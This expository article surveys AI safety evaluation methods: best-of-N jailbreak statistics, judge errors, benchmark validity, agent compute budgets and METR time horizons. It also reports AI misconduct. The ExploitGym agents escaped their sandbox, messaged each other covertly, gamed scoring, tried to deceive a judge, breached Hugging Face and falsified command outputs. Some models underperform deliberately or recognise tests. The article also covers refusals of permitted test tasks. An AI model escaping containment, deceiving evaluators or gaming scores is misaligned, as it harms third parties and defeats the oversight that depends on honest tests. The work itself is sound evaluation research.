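The two models would look equally safe in a single-attempt test, but at 50 attempts the gap between them is 20 percentage points. A persistent attacker can eventually get the first model to comply with any request, while half the requests will never work on the second.

Some published comparisons are unequal in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established rival. The study drew 392 answers per request for its own method, across 49 sampling settings, and counted a success if the best-scoring answer passed. It drew only one answer per request for the rival. With 392 answers, even a request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed about 98% of the time.

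When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with one answer per request, the success rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings. They then sent each of the 160 prompts mentioned above, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness of its answers turned up. The success rate was 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had reached 0.88 on that model, and most had stayed below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the better methods' success may have come from repeated attempts rather than ingenuity.

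The number of attempts can also change which method scores higher. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two methods on a small open model with 50 requests. One method had a single attempt per request and succeeded on 32%, while the other had up to 25 attempts and succeeded on 64%. When they allowed each method five attempts, the first rose to 66% and the second fell to 16%. They had also changed how the second method searches, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal. They ran the experiment only once.

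Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, looked for a way to predict the result. They assume that the per-attempt probabilities vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately

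1 − c × N^(−a)

where c and a depend on the shape of the curve. The share of requests that still hold out shrinks by the same factor each time the attacker makes ten times as many attempts. If a is 0.4, for example, each tenfold increase leaves about 40% of the previous holdouts. From 100 attempts per request, the researchers predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

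The formula uses a beta distribution, which gives no request a probability of exactly zero, so the predicted rate always climbs towards 100%. A forecast far enough ahead would therefore be badly wrong for the second model in the table, which never answers half the requests. Testers can't easily establish whether real models have requests they will never answer, since seeing no success in 1,000 attempts doesn't rule out one in the next 10,000.

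The right way to combine results from repeated attempts depends on the attacker. An attacker with a script and some time can retry, so a benchmark for that threat should count a request as broken if any attempt works. For a curious teenager who asks once, the single-attempt success rate better reflects the risk. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, so that readers can find the rate for the attacker they are worried about.

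### Judges and their mistakes

The judge that needs the least computation is a keyword search, which counts any answer as a success unless it contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot help". Nguyen and colleagues compared it with two other judges across eight attacks and three small open models. One was a classifier trained on human preferences. The other was a language model that followed the instructions of StrongREJECT, an existing benchmark, to check whether an answer refuses and rate how specific and convincing it is.

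The three judges' scores differed most for an attack that translates requests into languages the models know poorly. Its success rate was 96.0% under the keyword search, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the language model. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving any help with it.

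In another experiment, the researchers sent 50 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero according to all three judges. With 100, it was 100% according to the keyword search, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the language model. One of the researchers also read the answers and estimated about 42%, though without a formal rubric. So the model probably gave harmful answers to about half of the requests it had first refused, and the keyword search roughly doubled the figure by counting gibberish.

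Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and a tester collects 100 harmless answers to a request, the judge will flag at least one of them 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human labels to document this problem. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate was one that generates many variants and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful. When the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, that attack came last.

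The title refers to a broader finding that four automated judges did little better than chance at matching the human labels. For one judge and one model, a standard measure of how well scores separate harmful from harmless answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People labelled only answers that a separate automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result is therefore good evidence that judges are unreliable on difficult answers from models under attack, but it doesn't mean that half of all verdicts are wrong. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels.

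Mistakes do the most damage to comparisons when they fall unevenly. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. They imagine two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time about each. Suppose the judge flags 90% of the first system's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones. The expected rate is then 0.60. If it flags 76% and 16% for the second system, the expected rate is 0.46. The second system looks considerably safer, though the only difference is in how well the judge reads its answers.

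Something like this seems to happen with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Either at least one judge ranked the models wrongly, or the two judges used different definitions of success. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack, which researchers rarely do.

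### Swapping the judges and the questions

Comparing two published benchmarks can't show whether they disagree because of their questions or their judges, since both differ. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separated the two by mixing the prompts and judges of HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions, five safety benchmarks that take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. The study tested all 25 pairings of prompt set and judge on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five judges scored that answer.

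Changing the judge affected the results more than changing the prompts. For the median model, the standard deviation of the unsafe rate was 0.155 across judges and 0.099 across prompt sets. The researchers rightly call this only suggestive, since judges produced the larger spread for just 8 of the 13 models. Each judge was also a combination of model, instructions, rating scale and threshold, and the experiment can't show which of these matters most.

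The most extreme case was ForbiddenQuestions, whose own judge rated 0.974 of the answers to its prompts as unsafe. For the same answers, StrongREJECT's judge gave about 0.45, HarmEval's 0.35, HEx-PHI's 0.29 and JailbreakBench's 0.12. The ForbiddenQuestions judge counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details. If the threat model is a novice who needs practical help, the stricter rule is much closer to s. The looser rule might suit a company that doesn't want its chatbot to discuss certain subjects at all, but when a judge flags 97% of answers, its scores hardly distinguish one model from another.

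The benchmarks agreed most about the safest and least safe models. Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest of the 13 under every combination that the researchers ranked. Two of the three models whose refusals had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. The order of the models in the middle depended on the benchmark, and one model adapted for finance ranged across nine places. The agreement is of limited use, because few people need a benchmark to learn that a model with its refusals removed is unsafe, and a buyer choosing between two ordinary models is likely to be comparing ones in the middle.

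Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how closely different benchmarks agree when they rank the models on the same harm, using a scale on which 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. They compared this with how closely a single benchmark's rankings agree across different harms.

| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
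|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Different benchmarks will probably rank two models in the same order on willingness to help with fraud, but may rank them differently on privacy. The researchers read the prompts on which the judges disagreed most and found many borderline cases, such as questions about how data breaches expose private information. Some judges penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions.

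The second column of figures makes the fraud result less encouraging, because it shows that models that help with fraud also tend to help with everything else. A "fraud score" may therefore largely reflect a general willingness to comply. The figure for fraud is only 0.029 higher than the one next to it, and this part of the study was exploratory.

### Adding different behaviours together

Even with a perfect judge, an average can combine largely unrelated behaviours. HELM Safety, a public comparison run by Stanford University, averages five sets of tests into one number. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether its refusal tests measure a single trait, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. Three of the four candidate sets were already saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart, with average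 pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. That left only HarmBench, which had an average pass rate of 0.67.

HELM Safety's version of HarmBench has 398 usable requests, 100 of them for copyrighted text. A model that reproduced all the copyrighted text but refused every dangerous request would get the same score as a model that complied with 100 of the dangerous requests and refused the rest, because both would pass 298 of the 398.

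To see whether real models differ in this way, Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each pass or fail as the result of a model's underlying ability and the item's difficulty. If refusal is a single trait, one ability per model should be enough to predict which items it passes. The researchers withheld a fifth of the results from 81 models and predicted them from the rest. The best version with one ability per model had a prediction error of 0.322. Giving each model three abilities, for direct requests, requests with background material and requests for copyrighted text, cut the error to 0.258.

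Copyright differed most from the rest, which makes sense because whether a model can recite a song lyric depends largely on what it memorised in training. A model may "pass" simply because it doesn't know the words. When the researchers dropped the copyright items, separating direct requests from those with background material still improved the predictions, though by less.

They also found 13 items on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models performed differently even when their overall tendency to refuse was the same. Only one such item remained after they matched the models separately on each type of request, so much of the apparent difference between the companies may come from mixing the three types. Some of the difference may still be real, because the finer matching uses the same items it is meant to check and can hide real differences.

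HELM Safety uses two language models as judges, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only when both judges gave it full marks. HarmBench's original classifier might produce a different pattern of results. But the objection to averaging copyright scores with weapons scores doesn't depend on that pattern.

A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem between benchmarks. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a popular test of social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model, so a company could improve its reported bias score by making the model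 better at reasoning, without making it any fairer.

Desai and colleagues note that when two benchmarks for "bias" agree only weakly, both may still be good measures, but of different things that share a name.

### Defining the harm first

Many of these disagreements start before anyone writes a question or picks a judge. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that AI researchers should work as social scientists do when they measure contested ideas such as democracy. They describe four levels:

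1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "harmful".
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including what an observer would look for.
3. The instrument is the practical machinery, such as the prompts, the judge's instructions and the rule for adding up.
4. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

Their example is text that demeans social groups. At the second level, a researcher might choose particular groups and list patterns to look for, such as comparing people to animals or a disease. At the third, the researcher decides who will look for those patterns. Linguists may be better at spotting them, but members of the groups may notice things that linguists miss.

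Keeping the second and third levels apart separates arguments about what counts as harm from arguments about whether a judge applies that definition correctly. Lawyers and ordinary users have as much to contribute as programmers to the first kind, such as whether an explanation of data breaches counts as a privacy harm. The second kind is technical, and researchers can settle it by checking the judge's verdicts. Many benchmarks go straight from the word "harmful" to a judge's instructions, which leaves the definition inside those instructions, where few outsiders will look for it.

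*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often benchmark designers do this groundwork. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, published up to 2024. Of these, 78.2% included a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Of the 445 benchmarks, 53.4% included evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

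The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, and only 8.1% were about alignment, the category closest to safety, so the figures for safety benchmarks could be better or worse. Reviewers also had to use judgement, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. They note that alignment benchmarks often try to measure contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Language models served as judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks, while 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches to a known answer. The problems with automated judges are therefore more serious for tests of harmful requests than for benchmarks as a whole.

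Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which people can observe directly, from a construct, which they can't. A benchmark with a weak definition can still support modest claims, particularly about a criterion. For example, HarmBench supports the claim "This model refused more of these 398 requests, according to these two judges" well. "This model is more inclined to refuse harmful requests" is a claim about a construct, so it requires evidence that the list covers the relevant requests, that the score agrees with other measures of refusal, and that the result holds outside the test.

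Stewart and colleagues apply a stricter theory, under which a test is valid only if the trait exists and differences in the trait cause the differences in scores. By that standard, HarmBench's total isn't a valid measure of refusal, because the responses don't fit a single trait. Salaudeen and colleagues would ask which narrower claims the same data can support. Under either approach, someone choosing a model would ask for much the same separate scores, covering direct requests, requests with background material, and copyright.

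## Test conditions and the behaviour of the tested model

Even with good questions and a perfect judge, a model's score depends on the resources it is given. Evaluators increasingly test AI agents, which are models that run commands and act on the results over many steps. An agent that fails a hacking task in two hours might succeed in six. An agent with the necessary skill might also fail because it refuses the task or a filter blocks it. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Two teams that elicit the same model differently can publish very different scores.

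### One model, four scores

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) turns 898 real security flaws into tasks for AI agents. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Chrome and similar browsers that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to build a working attack that runs code without permission, and prove it by retrieving a hidden "flag", as in a capture-the-flag challenge. Because an agent could also get the flag through an easier flaw nearby, a second AI agent reads the record of the run to check that the attack used the assigned one.

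Wang and colleagues gave each agent one two-hour attempt per task, with the target's usual defences and the developers' safety filters switched off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, and five other models solved between 4 and 54. GPT-5.5's results are very different under other conditions or another scoring rule.

| Conditions and scoring rule | Tasks solved by GPT-5.5, out of 898 |
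|---|---|
| Filters and defences off, any flaw counts | 210 |
| Filters and defences off, only the assigned flaw counts | 120 |
| Filters off, defences on (tried only on the 120 tasks above) | 21 |
| OpenAI's default filters on | 0 |

The four figures measure different things. The 120 is useful for comparing models because every model is tested on the same flaws. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the 210 is a better guide to what the model can break when nothing protects the target. Real targets usually have their defences on, which makes the 21 more realistic. The zero applies to an ordinary customer who types a plain request, but not to someone who has learned to get around the filters.

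Anthropic sells one model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations can apply for approval to use Mythos. A hacking test of Fable measures the model and its safeguards together, while a test of Mythos comes closer to measuring the model alone.

Even with the filters switched off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds because of its training. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, fewer than the 15 solved by the older Opus 4.6, and often gave up early after concluding that nobody could exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview received a file of instructions that the other models did not get. The ranking therefore reflects willingness, persistence and prompting as well as skill.

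### Computing budgets

Testers usually limit an agent's computing budget by capping the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it can read and write. For *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, kept the model the same and changed only the cap. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance of completing tasks that take about four hours. For the best models, the same increase raised the task length from roughly 2 hours to 14.

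Tight token caps affect the longest tasks most. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour and billions for one that would take a week. An expert would need about 20 hours to attack one of AISI's practice networks, and no model completed that attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

However, the token budget isn't the only limit on how long a task a model can complete. In AISI's data, the tokens needed grow in proportion to the time a task takes a human, or a little more slowly. If tokens were the only obstacle, 20 times the budget should let a model complete tasks at least 20 times as long, but the actual gain was six- or sevenfold.

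Extra computing also helps newer models more than older ones. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. AISI's estimate of how fast hacking ability had grown over the past year was about 60% higher with a limit of 50 million tokens than with a limit of 2.5 million. A low limit can lead a test to understate both what a model can do now and how quickly models are improving.

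*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each run allowed 5 to 30 million tokens and up to 999 submissions. In one version, the agent was told after each submission whether its answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, but feedback and larger budgets helped much more on some than on others. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

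Feedback should depend on the threat. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, so telling the agent immediately whether its attack worked is fairly realistic. A novice growing a virus may wait days for a result and still not know what went wrong, so a test with instant feedback would make the model look more useful than it is.

AISI has a good reason to keep low token caps in some tests. It explained in May 2026 that without the 2.5-million-token cap, its models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate the length of task they could manage. Capped scores understate ability but allow models to be ranked. Estimating the worst a well-funded attacker could do requires the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound.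 On AISI's practice networks, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% with no sign of levelling off, and AISI notes that the person running the model needs no technical skill to raise it.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. It is a measure of human working time, not of how long the model runs. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve. In its usual form, a model with a time horizon of h has the following odds of completing a task that takes a person time t:

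odds of success = (h / t)^β

The number β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the odds of success are even. If β is 1, a task of length h/4 has four-to-one odds of success, which is an 80% chance.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the best public models had reached a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures come mainly from software tasks whose answers a computer can check.

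The 50% success threshold is a choice. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of just under seven hours and a 98% horizon of about 33 minutes. A criminal who can retry without penalty might accept a 50% success rate. An attacker who would be caught after one mistake needs far greater reliability, and so does a company that leaves the model to work unsupervised.

The kind of task matters just as much. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also had models design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that, in the company's own research, agents working unaided completed 46% of tasks that would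 take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that METR-style time-horizon estimates at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures. The METR-style estimates are converted from an index of other benchmark scores, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. But even the 46% figure suggests that a model with a one-day horizon on checkable tasks may have a horizon of a few hours on ordinary research.

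The statistician Fithian (2026) also questioned the time-horizon scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

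The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts, and a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

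METR is running short of difficult tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, and still could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. It concluded that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and some information from Anthropic.

### The Hugging Face incident

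In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym to estimate the most its models could do in a cyberattack. It therefore turned off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking, according to OpenAI (2026). The agents worked in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

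Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

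The benchmark contributed to the problem. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the assigned flaw can't lead to a working attack. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking anything.

The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they had obtained those flags. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received a perfect score straight away. They instead spent days trying to deceive the judge they expected, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

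OpenAI said in July that the agents wanted the test solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled 97 as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these labels closely, so it is uncertain which motive was the main one. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

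If the models had submitted the flags, OpenAI would have seen 898 successes out of 898, including about 270 to 360 on impossible tasks. It could not have learned from that score whether the models could exploit the assigned flaws. Given the designers' estimate, any score much above 70% would be a sign of cheating or a faulty check. The impossible tasks also lower honest scores. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the tasks but 25% to 29% of the possible ones.

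The false score would also have left out the most dangerous thing the agents did, which was to break into a real company. That takes considerable skill, but ExploitGym gives no marks for it. OpenAI's capability test also produced some of the year's most worrying evidence about propensity, none of which would have appeared in the result.

In its September 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

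### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is probably being tested. A model that behaves well only when it expects to be watched would pass a propensity test and still be dangerous in use.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain an agent. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). This result is hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

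Anthropic also looks for test awareness that the model doesn't put into words. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores how strongly any sign of this awareness connects to a choice the model made. The score exceeded Anthropic's threshold in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a separate AISI test in which a pre-release version considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

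These percentages don't show how much the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model recognises a share a of test scenarios, misbehaves at rate r₁ in those, and misbehaves at rate r₂ in the ones it takes for real. Then

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

If awareness makes no difference, r₁ and r₂ are equal and the measured rate is accurate. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so r₁ is zero. A measured rate of 3.1% would then mean a real rate of 5.4% if the model recognised 43% of scenarios, and 78% if it recognised 96%. These calculations are only illustrative, because the awareness figures come from other tests and a model can consider that a scenario might be a test without being convinced that it is. But they support cheema's main complaint that Anthropic's system card reports how common awareness is and offers little or no estimate of its effect.

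Counts of a model's remarks about testing can be hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and their wording than to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also deliberately hide what it can do, which researchers often call sandbagging. It might do this if it had learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions or retraining. Unlike the early surrenders and refusals on ExploitGym, sandbagging would be an attempt to mislead the testers, but all three lower the score in the same way.

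When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the review helped to establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists as a limitation the possibility that those capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

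### Errors in opposite directions

Some of these errors make a model look safer than it is, and others make it look more capable.

| Source of error | What happens in the test | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget or poor tools | The agent runs out of resources before finishing | Less capable, so apparently safer |
| Refusals in a capability test | The model declines work that it could do | Less capable, so apparently safer |
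| Deliberate underperformance | The model fails on purpose | Less capable, so apparently safer |
| Evaluation awareness | The model behaves well because it suspects a test | Better behaved, so apparently safer |
| Cheating | The agent gets the marks without doing the task | More capable |
| Missing defences | Attacks work that would fail on a real target | More capable |
| Unrealistic feedback | The agent keeps trying until the tester confirms success | More capable |

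A score that understates a model's capabilities is usually worse for public safety than one that overstates them, because a developer may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. An inflated capability score might lead to unnecessary restrictions, or persuade a customer to trust a model with work it can't do. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since a model that treats a scenario as a game might behave more recklessly than it would with real people.

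Both kinds of error can occur in the same test, and testers can't assume that they cancel out. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. A small budget is also most likely to cut these tasks short. Cheating could therefore raise the pass rate on long tasks while a small budget lowers it, and the resulting score could still look plausible.

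### Remedies and their limits

Some benchmarks keep their tasks private, and keeping the scoring method private too makes it harder to cheat. The agents in the July incident used ExploitGym's public paper to work out the flags and anticipate the judge. But private material can still be exposed if the computer that stores it isn't secure, and these agents went looking for private datasets. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to discover flaws such as a third of the tasks being impossible.

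Reviewing transcripts works well when the reviewer has a narrow question to answer. Wang and colleagues had two AI judges decide whether each attack used the assigned flaw, and compared their answers with those of human experts on 58 runs. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. A question such as "What were these agents trying to do?" is much harder. METR's investigators spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The AI reviewers made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of their behaviour. METR also couldn't rule out that the reviewers were being deceptive, since the same model had taken part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained command results that the agents had falsified. Those METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it might have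 missed more convincing ones.

More realistic scenarios give a model fewer cues that it is being tested. Testers can copy the messy files, long histories and partly unclear instructions of real work, and they can run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of testing to see whether behaviour changes. A change reveals a problem, but if behaviour stays the same, the model may be consistent or may have recognised both versions as tests. Realism can also make testing more dangerous, because an agent with real tools and network access can do real damage.

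The alternative is to accept that models will recognise tests, and to train models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. Anthropic already asks this of Claude in its constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to act. Checking whether the training worked still requires situations that the model believes are real.

To counter deliberate underperformance, developers can train the model on similar tasks before the test and reward correct answers. A model that has been holding back should improve quickly, since it already has the skill. This method requires tasks with checkable answers and access to the model's parameters, which outside testers seldom have. A sudden improvement is also ambiguous, because the training may have taught the skill instead of revealing it. The method fails if the model never answers correctly during training, because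 there is then nothing to reward.

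## Comparing mitigations by their scores

To compare two mitigations fairly, a tester scores each one with the same model, tasks, attacker and judge. The tester also has to check how much each mitigation reduces the model's useful ability.

SecureBio came close to this ideal when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. Some had classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous biology and can block it. In one test, SecureBio asked each variant for help getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening.

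| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| All safeguards on, as released | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models refused every such request even with the classifiers off, so the 2.1% revealed a serious weakness in the new model's own safeguards. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the problem. Anyone who tested only the finished product would have missed the weakness, because the classifiers blocked everything. An attacker who got past the classifiers or a trusted customer given access without them would have found it.

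The variants all scored between about 59% and 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test questions they answered. The safeguards therefore changed which requests the model refused but left its knowledge of virology largely intact.

### Refusal training on HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench for this kind of comparison. In 2024 they ran 18 automated attack methods against 33 models and defences, using the same list of harmful requests throughout. They also trained their own defence, R2D2, by repeatedly generating new attacks against a small open model, Zephyr 7B, during training, so that it learned to refuse harmful requests while under attack.

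The attack method used in R2D2's training succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Meta's Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 did much better than R2D2 against several methods that worked differently. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the attack, and an average over 18 methods depends on which 18 the designers chose. R2D2 and Llama 2 also differ in both their underlying models and their mitigations, so a cleaner comparison is between R2D2 and the original Zephyr, which was far easier to attack.

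In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), researchers at Scale AI and elsewhere later had people attack several published defences using HarmBench's requests. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. More generally, defences with reported failure rates near zero have often failed against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change tactics to suit it. A low attack success rate is evidence about the attacks testers tried, and a defence tuned against those attacks has an unfair advantage in the ranking.

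### Knowledge removal on WMDP

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Li and colleagues published WMDP together with RMU, a method meant to remove that knowledge. RMU adjusts a model's parameters so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal activity, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activity as before.

In the 2024 results, Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, not far above guessing. Its score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from about 58% to 57%. The larger Yi-34B fell from about 75% to 31% on biology and lost two points on MMLU. The MMLU losses were small on average but larger in the subjects closest to the hazardous material. The models became much worse at introductory virology and computer security questions, which students might reasonably ask.

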